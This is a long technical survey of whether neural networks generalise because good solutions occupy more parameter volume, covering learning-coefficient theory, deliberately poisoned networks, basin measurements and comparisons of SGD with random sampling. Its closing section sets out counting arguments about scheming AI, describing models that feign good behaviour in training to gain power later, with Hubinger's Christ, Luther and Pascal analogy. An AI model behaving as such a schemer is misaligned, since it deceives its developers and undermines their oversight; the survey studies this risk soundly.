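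In the third row, the condition is $|xy|<\sqrt\varepsilon$. In the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive, the area under the curve $y=\sqrt\varepsilon/x$ is $\sqrt\varepsilon+\sqrt\varepsilon\ln(1/\sqrt\varepsilon)$, and the total area is four times this. The logarithmic term arises because two valleys of zero loss cross at the origin. This term makes the cross about eight times as large as the strip at this tolerance, although both have the same exponent.

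A lower exponent means more volume at small tolerances. When $m$ is 1, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so specifying a good enough setting takes $\lambda$ more bits. If the loss is bowl-shaped in all $d$ parameters, the exponent is $d/2$, as in the first row. Redundant parameters lower the exponent, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) concludes that a network can be much easier to compress than its number of parameters suggests.

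Lau and colleagues prove that the exponent stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse. Close to the solution, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which can change $c$ but cannot turn $\varepsilon$ into $\sqrt\varepsilon$. For the same reason, the exponent is the same whether we use ordinary volume or a starting distribution, as long as the distribution's density near the solution is smooth and positive.

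The exponent can change if a relabelling's inverse isn't smooth. For example, $t=s^2$ has a stretching factor of zero at $s=0$. A loss of $t^2$ near $t=0$ has an exponent of 1/2, but in terms of $s$ the loss is $s^4$, which has an exponent of 1/4. Replacing one parameter with a product of several, as an extra layer does, can also change the geometry. The exponent therefore depends on the network design, but stays the same under any smooth relabelling of the parameters whose inverse is also smooth.

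For a Bayesian learner, a solution's share of the posterior after $n$ examples contains a factor of about $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the solution's exponent. If two solutions fit equally well and have exponents 10 and 12, the first is favoured by a factor of about $10^8$ at 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that the learner's expected error on new data exceeds the best possible by about $\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ is now the exponent for the whole model. The theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD.

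Lau and colleagues also found a way to estimate the exponent in large networks. They start at a solution and take noisy training steps, with an added pull that keeps the parameters close to it, and record how far the loss rises on average. Multiplying this rise by $n/\ln n$ gives the estimate. They checked the method on networks with up to 100 million parameters and no nonlinear functions, for which the exponent is known from theory.

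They then trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with various settings. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower estimated exponent and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero. So the estimate can differ between solutions with nearly the same training loss. These changes could also affect accuracy in other ways, so the experiment does not show that the lower exponent caused the improvement.

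### Low exponents and bad fits

A low exponent does not guarantee good generalisation, because the exponent depends on how the network represents a function. For example, the polynomials $p_c$ all pass through the same four points on the line $y=x$. Suppose a learner has one parameter $t$ and computes $p_c$ with $c=1+t^3$. Every value of $t$ fits the four points. At $t=-1$ the learner computes the true line, but at $t=0$ it computes the polynomial that predicts 28 where the right answer is 4.

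Near $t=0$, $c$ barely changes with $t$ because of the cube. The values of $t$ that keep $c$ within 0.001 of 1 form an interval of length 0.2, while those near $t=-1$ that keep $c$ within 0.001 of 0 form an interval of length only about 0.0007. When closeness is measured by the squared difference between predictions, the exponent is 1/6 around the bad polynomial and 1/2 around the line. A learner that drew $t$ uniformly would be about 300 times more likely to land that close to the bad polynomial than to the true line.

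The essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* makes this objection with a different family of polynomials. It argues that the theory leaves out the two things that determine how a Bayesian learner generalises, namely its prior and its parameter-function map. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of *The Local Learning Coefficient*, was unsure whether the essay's example had the exponents it needed, but agreed that some model does. He replied that the exponent measures how complex a function is to represent *with a given model*, and is not meant to measure the function's complexity in general.

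That reply is right, and it limits what the exponent can explain. The $\lambda/n$ result doesn't remove this limit, because it applies once the data have ruled out the wrong answers. In the example, a fifth training point at $x=4$ would rule out the bad polynomial. The original puzzle was why networks generalise when many bad fits remain, and a preference for low exponents solves it only if low-exponent functions also tend to be the true ones. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* considers this likely for real networks, but notes that it is a further assumption.

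Defining the exponent in the limit of small $\varepsilon$ also causes problems. For the loss $x^2+10^{-8}y^2$, the exponent is 1, but the region of low loss looks like a strip, with an exponent of 1/2, until $\varepsilon$ falls below about $10^{-8}$. A Bayesian learner would need on the order of 100 million examples before the second direction mattered. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that in networks with many parameters, the approximation can have enormous errors at realistic amounts of data.

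Finally, *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that researchers have to choose how large a neighbourhood to examine. The loss $x^2y^4$ has an exponent of 1/2 around the point (0, 1) if the neighbourhood has a radius below 1. A larger neighbourhood includes points where $y=0$, and the exponent drops to 1/4, because a region's exponent is the lowest exponent at any point in it.

### Networks trained to fail

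Measuring the volume around bad solutions requires having some. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, produced them by "poisoning" the loss. Alongside the training set $D$, they used a second set $D_p$ from the same source and rewarded the network for getting it wrong. If $p_\theta(x,y)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the poisoned loss is

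$$\frac{1-\beta}{|D|}\sum_{D}-\ln p_\theta(x,y)+\frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{D_p}-\ln\big(1-p_\theta(x,y)\big),$$

where $\beta$ controls the amount of poison.

On a small problem with two intertwined spirals of points, SGD reached 98.5% test accuracy. Training with the poisoned loss from points along SGD's path led to nearby solutions that fitted the training data almost perfectly but had test accuracy below 53%, where guessing scores 50%. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cites this result against the idea that networks generalise because they cannot represent functions that generalise badly.

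Huang and colleagues repeated the exercise with an 18-layer network on the SVHN photographs of house numbers. The normal and the poisoned network had the same design, starting weights and training settings, and both classified every training image correctly. On test images, the normal network scored 97.1% and the poisoned network scored 28.2%.

Researchers measured the *basin* around a solution by moving away from it in 3,000 random directions and recording the distance $r$ at which the loss exceeded 0.1 in each. In $n$ dimensions, the basin's volume is a constant times the average of $r^n$. On SVHN, the basins of good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those of bad ones.

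Because volume scales as the $n$th power of width, a small difference in width can produce an enormous difference in volume. If the network had 269,722 parameters, like the 18-layer network that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the good basin would have to be only about 9% wider to have $10^{10{,}000}$ times the volume. They use this to explain why slightly flatter solutions could be overwhelmingly easier to hit. But it also means that a modest error in comparing widths could create or erase the whole difference. They guarded against the rescaling problem by adjusting for the size of the weights in each of the network's filters, but they still list the correct definition of volume as an open question.

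They also tested the reverse case, in which the simple solution is sharp. They arranged two classes of points so that a circle separated them but passed very close to many points on each side. SGD missed the circle and found crooked boundaries that kept a wide margin from most of the points. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because they changed which solution was flat and the outcome changed with it. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of volume from that of margin, and gradient descent can favour wide margins for reasons unrelated to volume.

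### The chance of drawing a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability that is easier to interpret, the chance that a network drawn from the starting distribution behaves almost identically to a given trained network. "Almost identically" means that the two networks' output probabilities differ by at most 0.01 on average, measured by KL divergence. Like Huang and colleagues, they count only parameter settings that they can reach in a straight line from the trained network without exceeding this limit.

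For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. This can happen if training has moved the weights to values that are very unlikely under the starting distribution. The true probability may also be much higher, since the method gives a lower bound.

Sampling random directions underestimates volume when a basin is much longer in some directions than in others. Take an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with a radius of 1 along half its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean. But a random direction has a component along the short axes, so it leaves the ellipsoid after a distance of only about 1.4. Nearly every sample therefore gives a volume too small by about 850 orders of magnitude, and taking more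 samples hardly helps.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, using information the Adam optimiser already collects, and correcting for the extra weight. Overestimates are much less of a danger, since the chance of overshooting by $m$ orders of magnitude is at most one in $10^m$. But lower bounds for two networks do not prove which has the larger volume.

With that caution, their results are in the same direction as the earlier ones. They poisoned an image network with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, and its estimated volume ended up smaller than the normal network's. The difference was visible even on ordinary training images, where the two networks performed equally well. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the normal network's after about 30,000 steps, around when its losses on the poisoned images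 and on ordinary new images diverged sharply.

When Scherlis and Belrose varied the limit on KL divergence, the volumes of both models grew roughly as the limit raised to half the number of parameters, as they would for a simple bowl. Other work has estimated local learning coefficients lower than this exponent. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the bell-curve prior cuts off the flat directions, or that similar behaviour is a stricter standard than low loss. The exponent could not distinguish the good network from the bad one in this experiment because it was roughly the same for both, so the difference in their volumes lay in the constant $c$.

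### More data, smaller basins

Poisoned networks must get the second set of images wrong as well as the first set right. That extra requirement alone might make their basins small, whether or not they generalise badly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) provides the missing comparison by adding correctly labelled examples instead.

They trained networks on different amounts of data and then measured the size of each network's basin using the loss on a small subset. On MNIST, a network trained on 60 digits reached a test accuracy of about 67%, and one trained on all 60,000 reached about 98%. Both networks fit the 60 digits, so both solve the small problem. The second network generalised far better, but its minimum was sharper, with a smaller region of low loss on those 60 digits around it.

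For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, the network trained on each amount of data had a larger basin than the networks trained on more data. This contradicts the claim that flatter solutions always generalise better, but it agrees with the volume hypothesis. Training on only 60 digits never finds the better network that more data produces, as one would expect if training tends to find large basins.

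Adding data also shrinks the basins that training finds. Fan and colleagues found that the largest distance they could move in parameter space before the loss passed the limit followed a power law, $r_{\max}\propto D^{\alpha}$, where $D$ is the number of training examples. The third column of the table shows the fraction of the radius that remains after a thousandfold increase in data.

| Images and network | $\alpha$ | Radius remaining | Test accuracy with 0.1% of the data | With all the data |
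|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 28% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 55% | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 10% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 20% | 23.0% | 75.5% |

On the same images, the basin's radius shrank less for the design that generalised better. Fan and colleagues suggest that a good design makes the loss on a small sample more like the loss on all the data, so new examples rule out less of the basin.

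Adding data with wrong labels shrank the basins more than adding the same amount of correct data, and poison making up about 3% of the training set was enough to produce a visible effect. So having to fit extra data explains part of why poisoned basins are small, but apparently not all of it. When Fan and colleagues held the data fixed and varied the training method, flatter solutions tended to do better on test data, as earlier researchers had found. Flatness is a reasonable guide for comparing solutions trained on the same data set, but not for comparing solutions across data sets, because extra correct examples improve a network while making it sharper.

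### One basin or all of them

All these measurements concern the neighbourhood of one trained network at a time. The volume hypothesis is about the total for each kind of solution,

$$\mu_0(\text{kind})=\sum_{i}\mu_0(\text{basin}_i),$$

where the sum runs over all the separate basins of that kind. A kind of solution with tiny basins can have the larger total if it has enough of them.

As with the CIFAR-10 photographs, there are $10^{10{,}000}$ ways to label 10,000 new house numbers, and nearly all of them are bad. If each bad labelling had one basin the size of the poisoned network's, those basins together would be about as large as a good basin 10,000 orders of magnitude bigger than any one of them. Huang and colleagues report that size difference as a minimum, so the real gap may be wider, and most labellings may have much smaller basins than the one they found. But their comparison of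 individual basins does not show that a random search would usually land in a good one.

Fan and colleagues use the same distinction to explain their exceptions. On the spiral problem and on arithmetic modulo 97, the trained network no longer had the largest basin once the training set was large enough. They propose that small basins like the trained network's are so numerous that together they occupy more parameter space than the larger basins. The differences in basin size were also modest in these cases, about as large as the variation between random seeds.

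The explanation is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it can account for a large basin by its volume and a small one by assuming there are many like it. Testing the hypothesis requires an independent estimate of the total volumes, which means sampling networks that fit the training data from across parameter space instead of measuring around the ones that training has found.

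## Does gradient descent behave like random sampling?

According to the volume hypothesis, a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data will usually generalise. Many of its supporters also claim that SGD ends at each kind of solution about as often as random drawing would. The hypothesis could be true even if this second claim is false, for example if randomly drawn networks generalise well but those found by SGD generalise better. Testing either claim requires networks from all over parameter space. Finding them takes a lot of computation, so every test so far has used a small problem or an approximation.

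### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

The idea that SGD draws samples is older than the volume hypothesis. With a constant step size, SGD approaches an optimum and then keeps moving around near it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes this movement with a stable probability distribution and shows that, with suitable settings, the distribution approximates a Bayesian posterior.

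The match would be exact for a process called Langevin dynamics, in which the parameters slide down the slope of a cost $C(\theta)$ while random noise pushes them equally in all directions:

$$d\theta=-\nabla C(\theta)\,dt+\sqrt{2T}\,dW_t.$$

Here $dW_t$ is the noise, and the "temperature" $T$ sets its strength. In the long run the process visits each setting with a probability proportional to $e^{-C(\theta)/T}$. If $C$ is the total loss plus a suitable penalty and $T=1$, this distribution is the Bayesian posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would follow this equation if its gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point in parameter space.

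That condition fails for networks that fit their data. When the loss on every example is zero, every batch has a zero gradient, so the noise disappears and SGD stops. Liu and colleagues also found that networks initialised from memorised labels stayed near those bad starting points, which a true sampler would eventually have left. Evidence that SGD resembles a sampler therefore has to come from experiments.

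Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, looked for the resemblance in functions instead of parameters. They compared two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits the training data $S$:

- $P_{\text{SGD}}(f\mid S)$, the probability that training ends at $f$;
- $P_{\text{B}}(f\mid S)$, the posterior probability that a randomly drawn network computes $f$, given that it fits.

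All these functions agree on the training data, so a function here means a list of yes-or-no labels for a test set. To estimate $P_{\text{SGD}}$, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, usually stopping as soon as the training error reached zero, and counted how often each list appeared. The counts are useful only if lists repeat, which requires a small test set. Two networks that disagreed as often as Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks would label 100 images identically only about 1% of the time. To estimate $P_{\text{B}}$, they used the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks.

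The two probabilities were close for several network designs, including ones that read text word by word. This held for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, film reviews and ionosphere measurements, and for Adam and other variants of SGD. $P_{\text{B}}$ varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the few functions with the highest $P_{\text{B}}$, which had low error and low complexity. Changing the batch size shifted Adam's results a little, and changing the step size could cancel the shift. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the parameter-function map is the main reason networks generalise and that the optimiser has a second-order effect.

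The evidence is strong against the idea that SGD treats all fitting functions alike, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects that matter in practice. If random sampling found the best function 10% of the time and SGD found it 50% of the time, the two probabilities would differ by a factor of five, and they would look almost equal on a scale that spans hundreds of orders of magnitude.

With the usual classification loss, the comparison also omits functions that random sampling favours but SGD misses, because Mingard and colleagues calculated the posterior only for functions that the optimiser had already found. They avoided this problem with squared error by sampling from both SGD and the posterior. The infinite-width approximation is another weakness. They mention that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences between Bayesian and trained networks after sampling networks of finite width.

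### Guess and Check against SGD

Chiang, Ni and colleagues did not use the approximation in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022), which proposed the volume hypothesis. They trained small networks with gradient-free methods, including Guess and Check. On small tasks these methods generalised about as well as SGD, so Chiang and colleagues concluded that SGD's bias is secondary.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the result to the starting weights. In their main example, they used each method to find 2,000 perfect fits of LeNet, an early digit-recognition network, to eight zeros and eight sevens from MNIST. When the weights started anywhere between −1 and 1, as in the work of Chiang and colleagues, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new digits and Guess and Check 82.8%. With properly scaled starting weights,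 SGD rose to 96.3%, while Guess and Check stayed at about 83%.

Weights between −1 and 1 are large for such a network. By the time it classifies every training image correctly, its scores are so extreme that the loss and its gradient are almost zero, and SGD practically stops. The usual practice, Kaiming initialisation, scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, so SGD can continue past that point. Guess and Check doesn't benefit from this scaling, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant changes the size of a ReLU network's scores but not which score is highest.

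Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 networks found by Guess and Check. These networks already made no training errors, yet SGD raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. The loss keeps falling after the last training error is gone, as in Soudry and colleagues' linear classifiers, and SGD moves to solutions with wider margins. Mingard and colleagues mostly stopped training at the first perfect fit, before this could happen.

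It is less clear how to compare the two methods fairly, because Guess and Check accepts any network without training errors, while SGD keeps lowering the loss after the errors are gone. Chiang and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing networks with similar losses. But scaling up a ReLU network's weights can lower its loss without changing its predicted labels, so they divided each network's output scores by the product of the norms of its weight matrices before computing the loss.

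Peleg and Hein object that this correction is misleading for networks of different widths. They divide instead by the steepest slope of the score at any training or test image. This reverses the original conclusion that wider random networks generalise better at a given loss, since under the new correction they generalise worse. With good starting weights, SGD's corrected losses differ too much from those of random fits to compare the two at equal loss. After a single pass through the data, however, the losses were still similar, and SGD already did better than the random fits.

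Peleg and Hein therefore based their main findings on plain test accuracy. When they widened LeNet from 269 to 43,746 parameters on MNIST, SGD's accuracy improved, but Guess and Check's accuracy hardly changed, and neither did the chance that a random network fits the training data. Adding layers made Guess and Check less accurate, while SGD got worse or stayed the same. Two other architectures behaved similarly. In these experiments, the benefit of width came from SGD, while the harm from depth came from the architecture. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

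The main weakness of these experiments is their small scale. Nearly all the runs had two classes and at most 32 training images, or 24 for CIFAR-10, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the size of the training set. Peleg and Hein extended the easiest case, telling zeros from sevens, to 128 images and saw the same pattern.

That extension is also evidence for the other side. If random networks labelled images as if by coin toss, finding one that fits 128 images would take about $3\times10^{38}$ guesses, which no computer could make. Guess and Check succeeded, so random networks must fit real digits far more often than that. Its accuracy of 83% is also well above the 50% expected from a uniform draw from all fitting functions. Random networks that fit the training data are therefore much more accurate than the counting argument for overfitting implies, but they still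 make more than four times as many errors as SGD's solutions.

### Measuring volume with a random walk

Guess and Check becomes infeasible for larger training sets, and so does examining every setting in turn. A network with only 100 weights, each −1 or 1, has about $1.3\times10^{30}$ settings. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Density of states in neural networks* that visiting them all, at one per nanosecond, would take more than $10^{13}$ years. Physicists face the same difficulty when they count the arrangements of a system that have a given energy, a number they call the density of states. The Wang–Landau algorithm, published in 2001, estimates this number by a random walk.

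For a network, let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of parameter settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. A walk that changes a few weights at a time and accepts every change spends its time in proportion to $g$, so it practically never reaches a rare pair of accuracies. If we knew $g$, we could correct for this by accepting a move from $(A,Q)$ to $(A',Q')$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right).$$

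The walk would then visit every pair equally often. In the network with 27 settings, for example, 15 fit the two training examples. If the true function is "always 0", 12 of those 15 get both remaining inputs right, two get one right and one gets neither. The rule always accepts a move from the group of 12 to the setting that gets neither right, but accepts the reverse move only one time in 12.

Since $g$ is unknown, the algorithm builds an estimate during the walk:

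1. Set $g$ to 1 for every pair.
2. Propose a change to a few weights and accept or reject it by the rule above.
3. Multiply $g$ for the current pair by a factor $f$ greater than 1, which makes a return to that pair less likely.
4. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace $f$ by its square root, clear the record of visits and continue. Stop when $f$ is very close to 1.

A pair of training and test accuracies that many parameter settings produce comes up often, so its $g$ must grow large before the visits even out. The final values of $g$ give the relative volume of each pair. A random setting with perfect training accuracy will probably have the test accuracy at which $g$ peaks among such settings. Mele and colleagues applied the method only to training errors, but other researchers have used it to study generalisation.

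### Random fits that beat trained networks

Ge Zhang's *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) compared the test accuracy of networks trained by Adam with the average over all weight settings at the same training loss. The task was to tell apart the two arms of a spiral from 40 noisy points. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight ReLU units, and their weights could take any value within a fixed range. The trained networks did worse in all eight comparisons, scoring between 71% and 78%, while the average over all settings lay between 83% and 87%.

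Zhang trained with only one optimiser and one step size, so better tuning might have closed the gap. The problem is also tiny, which is another reason for caution.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, applied the approach to larger networks. They treated each parameter as a particle moving along a line and defined a region's entropy as the logarithm of its volume. To speed up the walk, they combined the Wang–Landau method with techniques for simulating molecules. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary of the results, in many of their models the volume at low training loss is largest at a test performance similar to or better than that of highly optimised SGD.

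Yang and colleagues named this the high-entropy advantage. In the version published in 2026, they report that it is larger in narrower networks, and in one of their examples it vanishes once the network is wide enough. Peleg and Hein's results suggest a reason. If widening a network improves SGD more than it improves random fits, trained networks will eventually do as well as random fits. The advantage of random sampling would then be smallest in the wide networks people normally use.

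In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training data and generalises only after much further training. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the memorisation stage to a liquid that cools too fast and hardens into glass. On this account, gradient methods lower the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck at a solution that doesn't generalise. The high-entropy advantage was larger in this study than in earlier work, and an experimental optimiser based on the Wang–Landau method removed the delay in generalisation.

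Volume may matter for robustness too. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) took networks that had learned modular arithmetic and trained them to memorise noisy new data. High-entropy networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, dropped to about 75%.

These results are the best evidence that random fits can outperform trained networks. However, they come largely from one circle of researchers (Zhang also co-wrote the study by Yang and colleagues), and the most striking gaps are on small artificial tasks.

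### The gap as training data grow

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the tests gave different results because Peleg and Hein had used a few dozen examples and Yang and colleagues many more. Pakman and colleagues therefore ran the Wang–Landau method on training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. They used a base network with 75,958 weights, a deeper one with an additional layer and a wider one with about twice as many weights. Each weight is either −1 or 1, which makes the counting easier. The table gives the test accuracy of a typical random fit, followed by the average for gradient descent on the full training set.

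| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
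| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

For the base network on MNIST, the gap shrinks from 30.2 points to 13.5. In every row, it is smaller with 600 examples than with 30, but it never closes. If the comparisons with SGD are included, the gap widens again between 300 and 600 examples in four of the 12 series. For the deeper network on MNIST, for example, the gap to full-batch gradient descent grows from 8.3 points to 12.6.

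The accuracy gap between gradient descent and random sampling would narrow somewhat even if random sampling did not meaningfully catch up. The bound for Guess and Check implies that random fits become accurate given enough noise-free examples, provided the true function has a reasonable prior probability. If both methods approach 100% accuracy, the gap in percentage points must shrink.

The ratio of random sampling's errors to gradient descent's is a stricter test. For the base network on MNIST, random fits make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. From 30 to 600 examples, the ratio rises for all three networks on MNIST and falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST, so by this measure random sampling gets closer to gradient descent only on Fashion-MNIST.

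There is firmer evidence that fits become more alike as data accumulate. In every case, the peak in volume grew sharper with more examples, so random fits clustered more tightly around one test accuracy. With 30 examples, gradient descent reaches solutions that are extremely rare among the fits. Random sampling does badly there for the same reason as in the linear model, where it added noise in every direction that the data did not constrain.

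The networks' binary weights limit what we can infer about ordinary networks. Gradient descent needs weights that can change by small amounts, so Pakman and colleagues used a training method designed for binary networks. Its results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 10 points for SGD. Full-batch gradient descent did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 combinations of data and network, so the noise from random batches cannot explain the advantage over random sampling. The training sets were also small, at most 1% of MNIST.

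Data size does not explain all the differences between the tests' results. Zhang's spiral has only 40 training points, so by this explanation gradient descent should have had a large lead, but random sampling did better. The training criterion may matter as much. Zhang's comparison and the work of Yang and colleagues look at parameter settings with low training *loss*, while Peleg and Hein, and Pakman and colleagues, require only zero training *errors*. To reach a low loss, a network must give correct answers with some confidence, which excludes fits that barely get the training examples right. None of these studies varies the amount of data and the required loss together, so we can't yet say how much each contributes.

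### Width, depth and what theory adds

In matrix factorisation, where the learner reconstructs a table of numbers, random fits generalise worse as width increases and better as depth increases. Alexander and colleagues also worked out how fast the effect of width appears, by comparing a random fit with a single random draw of the weights made without looking at the data. For activation functions such as tanh and weights drawn from a bell curve, the two probabilities of generalising differ by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the width.

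With $d$ layers and no nonlinear functions, the probability that Guess and Check fails on a rank-one table is at most a constant times $1/d$. Multiplying many random matrices tends to produce a table close to rank one, so the prior matches the target better as depth grows. In experiments on five-by-five tables, Guess and Check did worse with more width and better with more depth, as predicted. Gradient descent did well at every width for linear and tanh networks, and somewhat less well for leaky ReLU networks, which the theorems do not cover.

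The result about width probably has little bearing on photographs. In the proof, each column of the table is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. These inputs are perpendicular, and a very wide random tanh network gives independent outputs for perpendicular inputs. Two photographs of a seven are far from perpendicular, so a random network that labels one correctly is more likely to label the other correctly too. Alexander and colleagues also note that they hold the required training loss fixed as the width grows, and that a stricter requirement might restore good generalisation.

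Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more favourable result for ReLU networks of any depth whose weights vary continuously within fixed limits. It extends the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues, which covered continuous weights only for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose that a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ computes the true function to within half of some tolerance. A network of width $W$ and depth $D$, drawn uniformly from those that fit $n$ examples to within the full tolerance, then misses it on new inputs with a probability of at most about

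$$\frac{wd\,WD}{n},$$

ignoring logarithms and constants.

The proof again relies on the many copies of a small network inside a large one. Because the weights are continuous, each copy must still work when all the weights change slightly. Small changes can grow from layer to layer, which introduces the factor $d$.

With $w=10$, $d=3$, $W=1{,}000$ and $D=10$, the product is 300,000, although the large network has about ten million weights. The bound still grows with width, so for a fixed number of examples it guarantees nothing once the network is wide enough. It therefore doesn't contradict Alexander and colleagues. The bound also covers training sets in which a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, where the guaranteed error is roughly $W\epsilon$ for suitably deep networks. At a width of 1,000, this is useless once more than one label in a thousand is wrong.

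Neither the theorems nor the experiments support a general rule about how size affects random fits.

| Study | Effect of more width on random fits | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Little change | Worse |
| Zhang | Worse | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Slightly better in five of six cases | Better in three of six cases |
| Alexander and colleagues | Worse, down to chance | Better |

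Depth may change which functions the prior favours, which would help explain the disagreement about its effect. More layers help when the target is one of the favoured functions, as in matrix factorisation with a rank-one target, and hurt when it isn't. Gradient descent gains more consistently from width than from depth. Width helps it in Peleg and Hein's experiments and in all six of Pakman and colleagues' comparisons between the base and wider networks.

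### Is the volume hypothesis circular?

Pakman and colleagues think that volume is either tautological or ill-defined as a fundamental explanation. A good solution is one that matches the true function, so saying that good solutions occupy more volume seems to assume what it should explain.

In the 27-setting network, for instance, the same volumes support the hypothesis if the true function is "always 0" and contradict it if the true function is AND. The hypothesis is therefore about how well a network suits a target, so we cannot establish it by studying the network alone.

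It would be circular to argue that good solutions must have large volumes because SGD found one. The experiments avoid this by measuring the volumes separately. Some of their results went against the hypothesis, so it is not a tautology.

The objection is right that the explanation is limited. Large volume can explain why a procedure that resembles random sampling succeeds, but not why certain functions have large volumes, which is a matter of simplicity bias, or why real tasks so often involve those functions.

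### Large networks and language models

The largest networks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* have about a million parameters, and current language models are many thousands of times larger. The random walk is slow even for small networks. Pakman and colleagues needed 645 hours on several graphics processors to run it for the wider network, which has 151,862 weights, with 600 MNIST images.

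Evidence from full-sized data sets is indirect. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which infinitely wide Bayesian networks generalised about as well as SGD-trained networks on standard data sets such as CIFAR-10. Similar accuracy is weaker evidence than similar functions would be, and results for infinitely wide networks leave out any effects that depend on a network's actual size.

Language models seldom fit their training text exactly, so there is no set of perfect fits to sample from. One could instead sample from all settings with a loss below some threshold, but the answer may depend on the threshold. Guess and Check is infeasible for networks of this size. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for a small language model covers only the neighbourhood of one trained network, so it doesn't show how a typical setting with the same loss would perform on new text.

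Developers also train language models in stages, usually first to predict text and then on particular tasks or on human ratings of the model's answers. Each later stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the random starting distribution no longer describes where training begins. The tests described here all compare random sampling with training on a single task. Whether volume predicts the outcome of a later stage, and which measure of volume would be right, remains untested.

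## Counting arguments about scheming AI

AI safety researchers took up the overfitting puzzle because they worried that models much larger than those in these experiments might behave well in training only as a means to some other goal. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this *scheming*; other researchers call it "deceptive alignment". A schemer understands how its developers are training it, and it earns high reward (good marks from the training feedback) so that it or other AIs can gain power later. Scheming is narrower than dishonesty. A chatbot that flatters users because they rate flattery highly misleads them, but it may have no longer-term plan.

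Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance of scheming for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation and was trained with standard methods on long, realistic tasks. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* puts the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from a disagreement about counting arguments.

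### Christs, Luthers and Pascals

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger gave one version of the argument. Borrowing an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, he imagined God looking for people who follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible turns out to require. Blaise Pascal would rather be doing something else, but follows it because he is afraid of hell.

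| Kind of model | Why it does well in training | Hubinger's count |
|---|---|---|
| Christ ("internally aligned") | It has exactly the goal that the developers want | Essentially one |
| Luther ("corrigibly aligned") | Its goal is to find out what the developers want and do it | More than one, because it can identify their wishes in several ways |
| Pascal ("deceptively aligned") | It has some other long-term goal and plays along for now | A huge number, because the goal can be almost anything |

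Hubinger assumes that the developers have added every training situation that would reveal that a model misunderstands its task. All three kinds of model then know what the developers want and behave identically in training. Which kind training produces depends on its *inductive biases*, the factors other than the data that determine which of several equally good fits it finds.

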